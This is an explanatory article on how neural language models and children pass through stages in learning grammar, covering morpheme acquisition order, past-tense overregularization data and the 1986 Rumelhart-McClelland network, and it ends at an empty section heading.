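# Developmental stages in neural language models and the comparison with child language acquisition

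## Why the order of learning is evidence about what has been learned

Children acquire their first language in stages. They say single words before they combine words, combine words before they master most grammatical endings, and make errors along the way that the adults around them do not. Neural language models, networks that learn to predict words in text, also go through stages. Partway through training, a model handles some parts of grammar well and others badly, and these strengths and weaknesses change as training continues. Psycholinguists, who study how people learn and process language, have long used children's stages and errors as evidence about what children know. Researchers have applied the same reasoning to neural networks since the 1980s, and *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) extended it to modern language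 models.

Two learners can end up saying the same things for different reasons. One child might have memorized "dogs", "cats" and every other plural she has heard, while another has a general rule for adding -s. Nobody could tell them apart by how they form the plurals of familiar nouns. Earlier on, though, only the child with the rule is liable to say "foots".

Korean provides unusually clear evidence that adults who speak the same language may have different grammars. After watching Cookie Monster eat two of three cookies, one Korean speaker might accept the Korean for "Cookie Monster didn't eat every cookie" as true while another rejects it. In a 2007 experiment by Han, Lidz and Musolino, most speakers either accepted such sentences nearly every time or rejected them nearly every time. The researchers proposed that Korean speakers have one of two grammars. In one, the verb moves to a higher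 position in the sentence and takes the negation with it; in the other, the verb stays low. The verb comes last either way, so children hear almost nothing that could show them which grammar to adopt. *Grammar Selection in the Absence of Evidence* (2013) reported judgments from 31 adults, 26 of whom returned a month later. Individuals gave largely the same judgments in both sessions and for both Korean ways of forming a negative. In a second experiment, children's judgments did not correlate with their parents'. Lidz acknowledges in *Parents can help, but children take a DIY approach to learning language* that the study was small, but if it is right, a parent and child can talk every day while their grammars differ.

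In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved the same point for a very simple neural network, which multiplies its input x by one table of numbers, W₁, and then by another, W₂. The output is W₂W₁x, and the intermediate result W₁x is the network's internal representation of the input. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹Q cancels, but changes the internal representation from W₁x to QW₁x. Similarly, multiplying a number by 2 and then 3 gives the same answer as multiplying it by 1 and then 6, but the intermediate value differs. This freedom is large enough that Braun and colleagues could choose a solution whose internal representations traced the shape of an elephant. Requiring good performance on new inputs did not remove the freedom, but requiring the network to keep working when its weights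 were given small random disturbances did narrow it.

Different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in a finished learner, so the history of its learning provides further evidence about which mechanism it uses. Naomi Saphra gives an example in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). In some trained models, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure have similar internal representations. This may be because the model tracks grammar, or simply because such words often occur together, like "football" and "match". Earlier in training, models mostly encode local information, and they learn long-distance relations more easily when they can build them out of short familiar phrases. That favours the grammatical explanation, though Saphra adds that observing a process cannot establish causes without an intervention.

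### The child's sequence

The first change is in how infants perceive speech sounds, which the language around them has already altered by six months. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, puts the first spoken words at about twelve months. Children then begin to combine words. In 1963 the psychologist Martin Braine described many of these combinations as a fixed word plus a slot, as in "my Mommy", "my Daddy" and "my milk". Ambridge (2024), in the encyclopedia article *Language Acquisition*, calls this scheme important but far too coarse. Inflections, the endings and other changes of form that mark things like number and tense, spread through children's speech mostly between the ages of two and four. During those years and later, children also learn complex sentences, such as those with one clause inside another.

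The ages in such a sketch depend heavily on the test. Ambridge reviews experiments with invented verbs, in which children heard sentences like "the duck is meeking the bunny". Some children under two could pick out the matching video, although the effect is fragile, but children mostly fail to produce such sentences until around their third birthday.

Within this larger sequence, the best-known order comes from the psychologist Roger Brown's *A First Language* (1973). Brown followed three children under the names Adam, Eve and Sarah and traced 14 grammatical morphemes. A morpheme is the smallest piece of language with its own meaning or grammatical job, so "dogs" contains two. Brown counted a morpheme as mastered once the child supplied it in 90% of the places where adult English requires it. The transcripts are now part of CHILDES, a public archive of recorded conversations with children,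 from which researchers also sample what adults say to children. The order below follows a summary by the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA).

| Place | Morpheme | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present progressive -ing | Doggie sleeping |
| 2 | in | Ball in box |
| 3 | on | Hat on chair |
| 4 | Regular plural -s | Two shoes |
| 5 | Irregular past | Daddy went out |
| 6 | Possessive 's | Mommy's bag |
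| 7 | Uncontractible copula | They were cold |
| 8 | Articles | The bird, a bird |
| 9 | Regular past -ed | She walked |
| 10 | Regular third person -s | He sings |
| 11 | Irregular third person | She has one |
| 12 | Uncontractible auxiliary | They were playing |
| 13 | Contractible copula | He's tall |
| 14 | Contractible auxiliary | She's eating |

The copula is "be" as the main verb, and the auxiliary is "be" helping another verb. Either is contractible where English allows a short form like "he's". JCU's *Brown's stages of language development* (2024), a university teaching sheet, puts the irregular past at 27 to 30 months, the regular past at 35 to 46 months, and the last four morphemes at 41 to 46 months. So children begin using forms like "went" well before they master -ed, which is the background to errors like "goed".

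### Four inferences and what else could explain them

When children in different homes learn things in the same order, they presumably share either a bias in how they learn or a regularity in what they hear. Brown's three children learned grammatical morphemes in very similar orders, and *A cross-sectional study of the acquisition of grammatical morphemes in child speech* (de Villiers and de Villiers, 1973) found nearly the same order in samples from 21 children aged 16 to 40 months. In that study, a morpheme's place in the order correlated with its grammatical and semantic complexity but not with how often parents used it, which suggests that the order comes from the learner rather than the input. But *Relationships between parental input frequencies and children's language acquisition* reanalyzed Brown's data and found that parental frequency and age at mastery were highly related in all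 three families. Both studies cover too few morphemes and families to settle whether the shared order comes from the learner or the input.

The stability of the order is also in some doubt. James and Khan (1982), in *Grammatical morpheme acquisition*, recorded three other children over nine months, and the order in which these children acquired the morphemes correlated only weakly with Brown's. The 21-child sample seems the better guide, though it covers each child at only one point in time, so it shows an order across children more directly than an order within any one child.

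Errors are informative for a different reason, because a child cannot have copied something that nobody around them says. Ambridge, Pine and colleagues (2013), in *The retreat from overgeneralization in child language acquisition*, list "unsqueeze", "sitted" and "Don't giggle me" among children's inventions. Verbs like "bounce" can be used in two ways ("the ball bounced" and "she bounced the ball"), and a child who says "Don't giggle me" seems to have extended this pattern to "giggle".

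However, the child may have heard the odd string inside a longer one. "He like cake" looks like a failure to apply the rule for third-person -s, but the same words appear in the same order in "Does he like cake?" Similarly, "What he is eating?" could be a remembered "he is eating" with "what" added to the front. Ambridge reports that researchers still disagree about both errors.

Children who generalize to new words may not have learned a rule. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a picture of an invented creature, a "wug", and then a picture of two. 97% of children aged five and over said "wugs", as did 76% of younger children, and none of them could have memorized the word. Only 30 to 40% gave the right plural for invented words like "tass" and "gutch". A rule for forming plurals ought to cover all these words. If children instead work by analogy, "wug" should be easier, because it resembles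 "bug", "hug" and "mug", while hardly anything sounds like "gutch". However, children could still be using rules if they have to learn separately how to form plurals with an extra syllable.

If two abilities improve together in child after child, they may rest on one representation, so that a gain in it benefits both. In the sample that de Villiers and de Villiers studied, the average length of a child's utterances predicted which morphemes the child used correctly, and knowing the child's age did not improve the prediction. A single growing grammar could explain both the longer sentences and the more reliable endings, but improvements in memory or vocabulary could equally explain them by making everything else easier.

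The input can also affect whether skills develop together. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) compared language models trained on different kinds of text. In models trained on written text, knowledge of verb meanings and knowledge of syntax developed more or less in step, whereas in models trained on speech to children, verb meanings developed clearly ahead of syntax. The Korean speakers differ in whether they accept the unusual reading, but those who accept it with one kind of negation generally accept it with the other. General maturity would not produce this pattern, so the Korean judgments are better evidence for a common representation than joint growth is.

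Finally, children give up their errors. If a child once extended a pattern to "giggle" and later says only "Don't make me giggle", something now seems to limit the pattern. Ambridge and colleagues conclude that children gradually learn the finer properties of particular words and patterns, and become reluctant to put a word where it does not fit. They also find some role for adult feedback and for convention, a community's usual way of saying a given thing. But errors can fade without any new limit. A child may already know the right form but sometimes fail to recall it in time, so the errors disappear as recall gets quicker. Or she may attempt fewer such sentences. Testing her with invented verbs after the errors stop helps. If she still extends the pattern to suitable ones, she has kept the generalization and restricted it.

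### How a language model learns

A language model starts as a network with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training then repeats one cycle an enormous number of times. The network receives a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the item that actually comes next. It then calculates which small change to each weight would have made the correct item more probable and adjusts the weights accordingly, a procedure called gradient descent. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next items, so course slides from Vassar (2025) describe the training as self-supervised.

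Training reduces the loss, which for a single word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the text reads "The dogs bark" and the model gives "bark" a probability of 0.2 after "The dogs", the loss for "bark" is 1.61 in natural logarithms; at a probability of 0.02, it is 3.91. Psycholinguists call the same quantity surprisal and usually measure it in bits, using base-2 logarithms, which makes these values 2.3 and 5.6.

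Perplexity is e raised to the power L, where L is the average loss over a whole text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely items. A small model that Choshen and colleagues trained had a perplexity of 10.9 after 10,000 training steps and 6.7 after 70,000, as its average loss fell from 2.39 to 1.90. The perplexities of two models are comparable only if both models divide text into items from the same vocabulary.

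Researchers can save a copy of a model's weights, called a checkpoint, at any point in training and test it as often as they like, which they can't do with a child. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, says that public collections of checkpoints have made systematic studies of training possible. The Pythia family of models, for example, has public checkpoints and public training text. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that researchers should treat every model as a snapshot of a process, and ask why it developed a behaviour as well as what it does now.

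Language models have no exact counterpart to a child's age. Researchers instead track a model's progress by training steps, words seen or perplexity, and the choice matters because models and children learn from such different amounts of language. According to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), children hear roughly 100,000 to a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by age three. Developers routinely train even openly available models on trillions of words.

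A seed is the number that fixes the random starting point of a training run. Researchers sometimes treat runs that differ only in their seed as stand-ins for different children, but the analogy is loose because the runs share every sentence of their input, which not even twins do. Agreement between the runs could therefore come from either the learner's bias or the text. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who average over seeds assume the differences between runs are noise. That assumption is sometimes wrong. For example, Saphra's essay in The Gradient describes text classifiers that fell into distinct clusters depending on the seed. Her team had to examine several checkpoints to show that some runs were stuck, rather than just slower, while others moved on to a better solution.

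### Scoring grammar with minimal pairs

Checkpoints need a test that does not depend on conversation, since an early model cannot hold one. The usual test uses minimal pairs: two sentences that differ in one point, one grammatical and one not. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so its surprisals simply add up. Here is one pair with invented numbers:

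| Sentence | "The" | "dogs" | Verb | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs bark | 0.05 (4.3 bits) | 0.002 (9.0 bits) | 0.02 (5.6 bits) | 0.000002 (18.9 bits) |
| The dogs barks | 0.05 (4.3 bits) | 0.002 (9.0 bits) | 0.001 (10.0 bits) | 0.0000001 (23.3 bits) |

The grammatical sentence is 20 times more probable, so the model passes. It would pass just the same if the ratio were 1.01.

BLiMP, the standard English collection, has 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs, and each set tests one grammatical contrast. A model's score on a set is the share of pairs it gets right, and guessing gives 50%. Some pairs depend on meaning as much as form. In one, the correct sentence is "Galileo had talked to Bell" and the incorrect one is "This car had talked to Bell", because talking needs an animate subject.

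A model can pass some of these tests without learning grammar. Choshen and colleagues ran BLiMP on a model that uses only the frequency of each word and ignores context. It scored 100% on seven of the 67 sets, 98.1% on another, and 0% on eight. In one set about pronouns, always preferring "he" or "she" to "himself" or "herself" gives a perfect score. A network may therefore do well on a set early in training because of word frequency.

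### Types, tokens and irregular forms

Frequency itself comes in two kinds. Linguists distinguish tokens, the individual occurrences of words, from types, the distinct words: "the dog chased the cat" has five tokens and four types. (In work on language models, "token" also means the unit that a model predicts, which may be a whole word or a piece of one.)

The distinction between types and tokens matters most for English verbs. English has thousands of regular verbs, many of them rare, which form the past tense with -ed, as in "walk" and "walked". Fewer than two hundred irregular verbs, such as "go" and "went" or "hit" and "hit", are in common use, but they include many of the most frequent verbs in the language. A child who hears "went" a thousand times has heard a thousand tokens of one type, which should fix that word in memory but reveals little about other verbs. Hearing a thousand different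 verbs with -ed once each gives weak support for any single form but strong support for the pattern. Irregular verbs also have patterns that a learner can extend to new words, such as the one shared by "sing" and "sang" and "ring" and "rang".

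## What children get wrong with irregular verbs

A child who says "goed" has applied the regular past-tense pattern to an irregular verb, an error that psycholinguists call overregularization. Some children start doing this after months of saying "went". Their accuracy falls and later recovers, a pattern called U-shaped learning because accuracy plotted against age looks like a U. Researchers judge neural networks partly by whether they go through the same sequence. That comparison depends on accurate child data, and children do not go through the stage of constant "goed" that textbooks long described.

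### Invented verbs

Berko's 1958 study, *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, is best known for the "wug", but it also tested verbs. Children aged four to seven saw a picture of a man swinging an object and heard that he "knows how to rick". When told that he did the same thing yesterday and asked what he did, 73% of the children said "ricked".

Berko also tested a few real words. She found that 73% of the children supplied "melted", but only 33% gave the right past tense for the invented verb "mot", which takes the same ending. The gap was larger for nouns, where 91% said "glasses" but most failed to give the right plural of the invented noun "tass". Many of the children who said "melted" must have remembered it as a whole word, because they couldn't extend its ending to a new verb.

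The children who failed on "mot" and "bod" mostly repeated the verb unchanged, as in "yesterday he bod". They may have heard the final t or d as a past-tense ending.

### How often children say "goed"

The largest count is *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), in which the psychologist Gary Marcus and five colleagues analyzed 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances from the everyday speech of 83 children. They defined a child's error rate as

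overregularizations ÷ (overregularizations + correct irregular past forms).

The median overregularization rate was 2.5%. The formula excludes utterances like "Yesterday I come", because the child has not marked the past tense. Young children often say such things, so a period of "correct use" in these data means that the past forms a child produced were correct, not that she always produced one where English requires it.

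*Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990), an earlier draft covering 69 children, gives error rates for individual children. Of the 25 children with their own transcripts, only three had rates above 8%: Naomi (9%), April (13%) and Abe (23%). Adam and Sarah, two of the children Brown followed, had rates of 2% and 3%.

The children's monthly error rates show no short burst of constant errors, which a low average over several years could conceal. A child who made no errors for 28 months and then got 96% of her irregular verbs wrong for one month would average only 3.3%. In their worst months, the error rate was 6% for Adam, 12% for Sarah, 21% for Eve and about 50% for Abe. Children use correct and incorrect forms during the same period, sometimes within a few words of each other. Abe said "Daddy comed" and then, in the next sentence, "a doctor came". Children also correct their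 own overregularizations, but Marcus and colleagues knew of no report of a child changing a correct form into an error.

The initial period of correct use is real, at least for some children. Adam's transcripts contain 424 correct irregular past forms, over about eight months, before his first error. Sarah's contain 253, over about seven. Since errors are rare, a run like this could be luck. If a child's error rate were p from the start, the probability that her first n forms would all be correct would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For Sarah, with p = 0.031 and n = 253, this comes to 0.0004, and for Adam it is also below one in a thousand. Eve produced only eight correct forms before her first error, which would happen 54% of the time with no change in her error rate, so her data are inconclusive. Adam had earlier used 15 of his 23 overregularized verbs correctly, so his errors were not confined to new verbs.

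Overregularization errors then persist for years. Adam overregularized "feel" at 2 years 11 months and again at 5 years 2 months, in his last sample. *Why do children say "breaked"?* (Marcus, 1996) put the error rate at 4.2% for preschoolers, 2.5% for first-graders and 1% for fourth-graders. Adults still make the error about once in 25,000 opportunities.

Two other results are relevant to why children overregularize. The more often a parent used a verb's irregular past, the less often the child overregularized it. This held for 18 of the 19 children Marcus could test, with an average correlation of −0.34. The errors also began around the time children started to add -ed to regular verbs reliably. Adam used -ed in 8% of the places that required it before he began to overregularize, and in 73% afterwards.

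Children make far more errors in experiments than in everyday speech. In one experiment by Stan Kuczaj, Abe's father, children of five and six overregularized 49% of the time. Marcus and colleagues argue that such tests encourage errors by giving the child the base form just before asking for the past tense ("This is a girl who knows how to swing..."). Abe's spontaneous speech weakly supports this, since an adult had just used the base form before 10.4% of his errors but only 4.4% of his correct uses of the same verbs. The choice of error rate therefore matters when comparing children with a network that receives "swing" and has to produce "swung".

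### What a low average can hide

Maratsos, in *More overregularizations after all* (2000), accepted that overall rates were low but disputed what followed from that. A few very common verbs dominate any overall rate, and children soon get those verbs right. Four of Abe's verbs, with the counts that Marcus and colleagues reported, show the effect:

| Verb | Correct | Overregularized | Error rate |
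|---|---|---|---|
| say | 277 | 3 | 1% |
| see | 158 | 5 | 3% |
| find | 142 | 3 | 2% |
| come | 19 | 54 | 74% |
| All four pooled | 596 | 65 | 10% |

Abe got "come" wrong three times out of four, but his pooled error rate across the four verbs is only 10%, because 588 of the 661 utterances contain the other three. Averaging the four verbs' error rates instead gives 20%.

Pooling children has a similar effect. Abe made 511 errors in 2,187 past forms, a rate of 23.4%, and the other 68 children in the 1990 draft made 293 in 9,327, a rate of 3.1%. The pooled rate is 7%, which is less than a third of Abe's rate and more than twice that of the other children. The median of the children's individual rates avoids this problem, but it would be the same if Abe's rate were 90%.

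Sparse recordings can also hide a period of errors, since most of the transcripts capture only 1 to 2% of what a child says. Suppose a child has to hear "saw" 50 times before she gives up "seed", and that a quarter of her past forms are wrong until then. If she hears "saw" 25 times a week and says "saw" or "seed" equally often, the period lasts two weeks, and the recordings will contain about one of her 50 attempts. Her error rate for the verb over three years would be 0.3%. For a verb that comes up once a week, the period would last nearly a year and the three-year rate would be 8%. On this reasoning, a long error period should be visible mainly in uncommon verbs.

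Maratsos found that Adam's errors were much more frequent on uncommon verbs. By his scoring, Adam's overall error rate was 3.6%, but it averaged 54% across the 22 verbs that appear fewer than ten times in his transcripts. Marcus and colleagues distrusted such verbs, since a verb recorded once can only score 0% or 100%. Maratsos replied that an average over many verbs is more reliable than any one of them. This seems right, but Adam may not yet have learned the irregular forms, in which case any theory would predict errors. Maratsos found that error rates stayed high even after the first correct use, though for Adam this finding rests on a handful of verbs, none recorded more than six times. Sarah's uncommon verbs show the same pattern at a lower rate.

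Abe's record is much stronger evidence. He said "ate" in his first month of recordings but continued to overregularize "eat" for many months. Maratsos examined the 15 verbs with the most data. Abe's errors declined slowly to zero on eight of them and never clearly declined on three, and he hardly ever made errors on another three. Only "fall" showed a sharp drop in errors soon after the first correct form.

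Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004), in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, addressed thin sampling by analyzing 330 hours of recordings of one boy, Brian, between the ages of two and four. The recordings captured 8 to 10% of his speech during the recording periods. His overall error rate was 7.8%, but it reached 43.5% in one set of recordings shortly before his third birthday. The rate averaged 23% for verbs he used fewer than ten times and 2% for the four he used most.

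Lack of exposure is unlikely to explain Brian's "goed". His mother says "went" 1,040 times in the recordings before his first error, which suggests he had heard the word more than 10,000 times. He had also said it himself 21 times on tape. He then said "goed" in six successive sets of recordings over about two months, including three times out of four in one set, before he stopped. He got "come" wrong on and off for almost a year.

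Brian is one child, and his overall error rate would be among the highest of the 25 children that Marcus and colleagues analyzed. But his data and Abe's show that an ordinary child can get a familiar verb wrong much of the time for months after learning the correct form. This is compatible with a median overall rate of 2.5%. A researcher comparing a network with children has to calculate the same kind of average for both.

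### Which verbs, and which errors

Accuracy on individual verbs rarely follows a neat U-shaped curve. Abe's error rates for "win", "come" and several other verbs rose and fell with no clear trend, and Marcus and colleagues called many of his curves chaotic. Some of this variation must come from small samples, since a verb recorded twice in a month can only have an error rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. Maratsos thought much of the rest was systematic. He pointed to frequency and to Joseph Stemberger's finding that Abe favoured whichever form contained the vowel he used more often, which would help explain why "comed" was so common and "finded" so rare.

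The sound of a verb matters in other ways too. Marcus and colleagues report that Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin (1982) pooled speech from 31 children and found error rates from 10% to 80% in different classes of irregular verb. Errors were especially common with verbs that end in a vowel that changes in the past tense, like "know" and "blow". The present and past forms of these verbs have little sound in common, so a child may find it harder to connect them.

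Kuczaj (1977), in *The Acquisition of Regular and Irregular Past Tense Forms*, compared five classes in 14 children, besides studying his son Abe:

| Change in the past tense | Example | Mean error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel only | bite, bit | 23.6% |
| Vowel, plus a final t or d | lose, lost | 16.3% |
| Whole word | go, went | 15.1% |
| Final consonant becomes d | make, made | 12.7% |
| None | hit, hit | 11.9% |

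Slobin proposed that children would make fewer errors with verbs like "lose" and "make" because the past forms already look partly regular. The averages give this some support, but individual children varied a great deal. Eight of the 14 never added -ed to verbs like "hit", while one added it two-thirds of the time.

The error rate for Kuczaj's children averaged about 21%, higher than in the later count. Marcus and colleagues attributed this to small samples, with a mean of 79 irregular past forms per child. That makes each child's rate uncertain but shouldn't raise the average, so some of the difference probably comes from the children or from how Kuczaj scored them. His results also complicate Brown's order of acquisition, in which the irregular past comes before the regular. Thirteen of the 14 children used the regular past correctly at least 90% of the time, but only three did so with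 the irregular past. Children say "went" early, but they take much longer to master irregular verbs as a group.

Children can also add -ed to a form that is already past, as in "wented" or "ated". A child who does this has evidently recalled the irregular form and added the regular ending anyway. In the 1990 draft, such double marking accounts for 117 of 804 errors, and Abe produced 95 of them. Kuczaj found that younger children mostly made errors like "eated", whereas four of the five oldest made more errors like "ated". At three, Abe made the "eated" kind of error four times as often as the "ated" kind, but at five he made only the "ated" kind.

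The reverse error, over-irregularization, applies an irregular pattern to a regular word, as in "pang" for "pinged". Kuczaj observed no such errors. Marcus and colleagues found very few, even when they counted forms like "brang", in which a child gives an irregular verb the wrong irregular pattern. Berko's test encouraged such forms with the invented verbs "bing" and "gling". Half of the adults changed the vowel in "bing", saying "bang" or "bung", and 75% did the same with "gling". Among 86 children, one said "bang", one said "glang" and two said "glanged". Most of these children did not know "rang" either, so they may have had too few examples to copy.

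### Blocking or a single system

Marcus and colleagues explain the errors with a rule that can add -ed to any verb and a memory that stores the irregular forms. When a child wants the past tense of "come", retrieving "came" from memory blocks the rule. If retrieval fails, the rule applies and she says "comed". Adults can make the same kind of error with the old verb "shend", which means "to shame". Most would guess "shended", but the correct past tense is "shent", and someone who heard it once today might well forget it within two years.

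If a child retrieves "came" with probability r, her error rate for "come" is 1 − r. This account predicts that errors will be rare once a child knows the irregular form, that common verbs will have the lowest error rates, and that errors will fade gradually as memories strengthen. It also predicts that errors will begin only when the child has acquired the -ed rule, and that error rates won't depend on how many regular verbs she knows or whether they sound like the irregular one.

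Long error periods are hard for the blocking account to explain. Abe's 74% error rate for "come" means he would have had to fail to retrieve "came" about three times out of four, even though he heard the verb constantly. Maratsos adds that Abe had an unusually good vocabulary and mastered other verb endings early, so a poor memory is an unlikely explanation. If retrieval instead takes hundreds of exposures to become reliable, Maratsos points out, blocking makes the same predictions as a rival account in which the child treats "came" and "comed" as genuine alternatives and drops "comed" only slowly, as evidence accumulates.

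The alternative to two mechanisms is a single associative system that learns all verbs through shared connections between the sounds of base forms and past forms. Rumelhart and McClelland built such a network in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1985). Learning "walked" and "talked" strengthens connections that also affect similar verbs, so learning many regular verbs can lead the system to add -ed to an irregular one. Frequent exposure to the irregular form counteracts this. The account can accommodate long error periods, and it predicts more errors as regular verbs come to dominate the child's vocabulary and on irregular verbs that resemble regular ones.

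The evidence on these predictions is mixed. Marcus found that the regular share of children's verb vocabulary grew faster before the error period than during it, the opposite of what the single-system account predicts. Irregular verbs that sound like regular ones, as "feel" sounds like "heal" and "peel", were no more prone to error. Those that sound like other irregular verbs were slightly less prone to error, though the average correlation was only −0.08. Marcus and colleagues account for this by proposing that the memory for irregular verbs is associative, while the rule remains separate.

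Brian's data suggest the opposite. His regular verbs began to outnumber his irregular ones at 2 years 9 months, and frequent errors started a month later. The timing fits a single system, but it would also fit a child who had just acquired the -ed rule. Plurals are a better test of the two accounts. In his mother's speech, regular nouns outnumbered irregular ones by at least 20 to one from the start, and Brian's plural errors ("mans") began three months before his verb errors. An influence of regular vocabulary would explain why the plural errors came first. However, Marcus had earlier compared ten children, using sparser recordings, and found no significant difference between plural and past-tense error rates.

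"Droved" is also hard for blocking to explain, since retrieving "drove" should have stopped the child from applying the rule. Marcus and colleagues suggest that a child sometimes retrieves the past form without the information that it is past, and so treats it as a base form. But 10 of Brian's 11 errors with "drive" were "droved", at an age when he already knew "drive". Maslen and colleagues consider this too persistent to be an occasional slip.

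The child data count against a version of blocking in which errors almost vanish once a child knows the irregular form. They do not show that children lack rules, because a rule and a memorized form can also compete gradually. Maratsos draws the same conclusion.

### What a model must reproduce

- A period in which the irregular past forms the learner produces are correct, followed by errors on some of the same verbs.
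- Errors that begin as regular marking becomes reliable, then continue for years alongside correct forms.
- Low overall error rates in most learners, with large differences between learners and high rates on some individual verbs.
- Fewer errors on verbs whose irregular past is frequent, and differences between verbs according to their sound.
- Many errors like "goed", fewer like "wented", and hardly any like "pang" for "pinged".
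- Extension of -ed to new verbs, with more difficulty when they end in t or d.

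## The 1986 past-tense network and the dispute over it

David Rumelhart and James McClelland wanted to show that a learner could say "goed" without having a rule for -ed. *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, their 1986 book chapter, describes an inflection network, which learns from pairs of forms such as "walk" and "walked", not from sentences. During training, the network produced correct irregular forms, then made errors on them, then produced correct forms again. Critics replied that Rumelhart and McClelland had caused this sequence themselves by changing the training verbs partway through.

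### How the network represents a verb

The network takes the sounds of a verb's stem and produces the sounds of its past tense. Since it has a fixed number of units, each either on or off, it needs a code that works for verbs of any length. Rumelhart and McClelland broke each word into overlapping triples of sounds. With # marking the edge of the word, the three sounds of "came" give the triples #ka, kam and am#. The code does not record the order of the triples, because the overlaps usually determine it.

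With 35 sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, and a network with a unit for each would need about two billion connections. Nothing it learned about one triple would carry over to a similar one, either. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore described each sound by a few properties, such as whether it is a vowel and where in the mouth a speaker makes it. Each unit stands for a combination of three properties, one from each sound in a triple. For example, one unit comes on for any vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, such as k and m. After dropping redundant combinations they had 460 units, and each triple turns on 16 of them. They then blurred the code by also turning on most of the units for similar combinations, so that similar words would share more units.

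### How it learns

The part that learns is called a pattern associator. It has 460 input units for the stem and 460 output units for the past tense, with a connection from every input to every output, or 211,600 in all. Each connection has a weight, which starts at zero. Output unit i adds up the weights from the input units that are on:

netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ

where aⱼ is 1 if input unit j is on and 0 if it is off. The output unit then comes on with probability

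p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(netᵢ − θᵢ)/T))

where θᵢ is the unit's threshold and T controls how random the response is. If T is 15 and the threshold is zero, a net input of 45 turns the unit on about 95% of the time, and a net input of −45 about 5% of the time. Because of this randomness, the same network can give different past tenses for one verb on different occasions, as children do.

During training, the program compares each output unit with the correct past tense. If the unit is right, nothing changes. If it is off and should be on, the program adds 1 to the weight from every active input and lowers the threshold by 1. If it is on and should be off, the program does the reverse. No unit stands for a particular verb or for -ed, and the training data don't mark which verbs are regular.

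A toy version with eight input and eight output units shows how this procedure can produce a dip. Each input pattern has three active units: one from units 1 to 3, one from units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two and swap 7 for 8 or 8 for 7, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. There are 18 such patterns, and Rumelhart and McClelland made one an exception, 1-4-7, which stays as it is. They first trained the network on only this exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each. Each output unit was then right nearly 90% of the time. Next they trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten passes through the set, the network treated the exception as regular, and after forty it still got units 7 and 8 wrong more than half the time. After 500 it was nearly always right.

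Seventeen of the 18 patterns push the weights towards swapping, which overrides what the network had learned about the exception. But the weights change only when the network makes an error. As errors on the regular patterns become rare, the exception causes a growing share of the changes, until the network gets both right.

### The training schedule and the dip

The full simulation used 506 verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network on the ten most frequent, eight of them irregular, for ten passes. They then added 410 verbs of medium frequency, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 passes. The regular share of the training verbs therefore rose from 20% to 80% between the tenth pass and the eleventh.

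During the first ten passes, the network did equally well on regular and irregular verbs. When Rumelhart and McClelland added the new verbs, its performance fell on the original irregular verbs but not on the regular ones. To classify the errors, they scored four candidates for each verb, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved", by how much of the output each accounted for. From about pass 11 to pass 30, the two forms with -ed together scored higher than the correct form. The correct form's score then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

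This dip is much deeper than most children's. Rumelhart and McClelland treat the scores as rough probabilities of saying each form, so for twenty passes the network would have produced forms like "gived" more often than the correct ones for some of the most common English verbs. This is closer to the stage of constant errors described in textbooks than to the behavior of most children, who rarely get such verbs wrong.

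The network matches children better in how its errors differ between verbs. Like the children in Bybee and Slobin's data, it made the most -ed errors on verbs like "blow" and the fewest on verbs like "feel" and "catch", though the match was poorer for verbs like "sing" and "break". As training went on, errors like "wented" also became more common relative to errors like "goed", as Kuczaj had found in children. The sudden change in vocabulary seems unlikely to have produced these details, so they are better evidence for the model than the dip is. The network made the most errors on verbs like "blow" even though it always received "blow" and "blew" as a pair, because the vowel changes in these verbs have little in common with those of other verbs. Children's trouble with "blow" may therefore not come from failing to connect it with "blew".

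### Eighty-six new verbs

Rumelhart and McClelland next tested the network on 86 less frequent verbs that it had never seen. This time they let it build any string of sounds, and counted a response if its strength was at least 0.2. Sorting their results by outcome gives:

| Responses at or above 0.2 | Regular verbs | Irregular verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct form only | 48 | 1 |
| Correct form and at least one other | 12 | 2 |
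| Wrong forms only | 6 | 11 |
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 14 |

Rumelhart and McClelland stressed that the correct form reached the threshold for 60 of the 66 regular verbs that got any response. In *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* (1994), Ling counted 37 of the 86 verbs as wrong or ambiguous. Both figures follow from the table. Ling's total is a little harsh, since it includes 13 of the 14 irregular verbs and no learner could work out "caught" from "catch". But a third of the regular verbs, 24 of 72, also lacked a single clear and correct answer.

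The network had learned a good deal about English. Whenever it added a regular ending, it used the correct one of the three pronunciations of -ed, and it produced "clung" and "wept" alongside "clinged" and "weeped". But some of its errors look unlike anything a person would say. It gave "membled" for "mail", "toureder" for "tour" and "squawked" for "squat". It also added two endings to seven verbs ending in p or k, as in "dripted" and "typted".

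### The case for a rule

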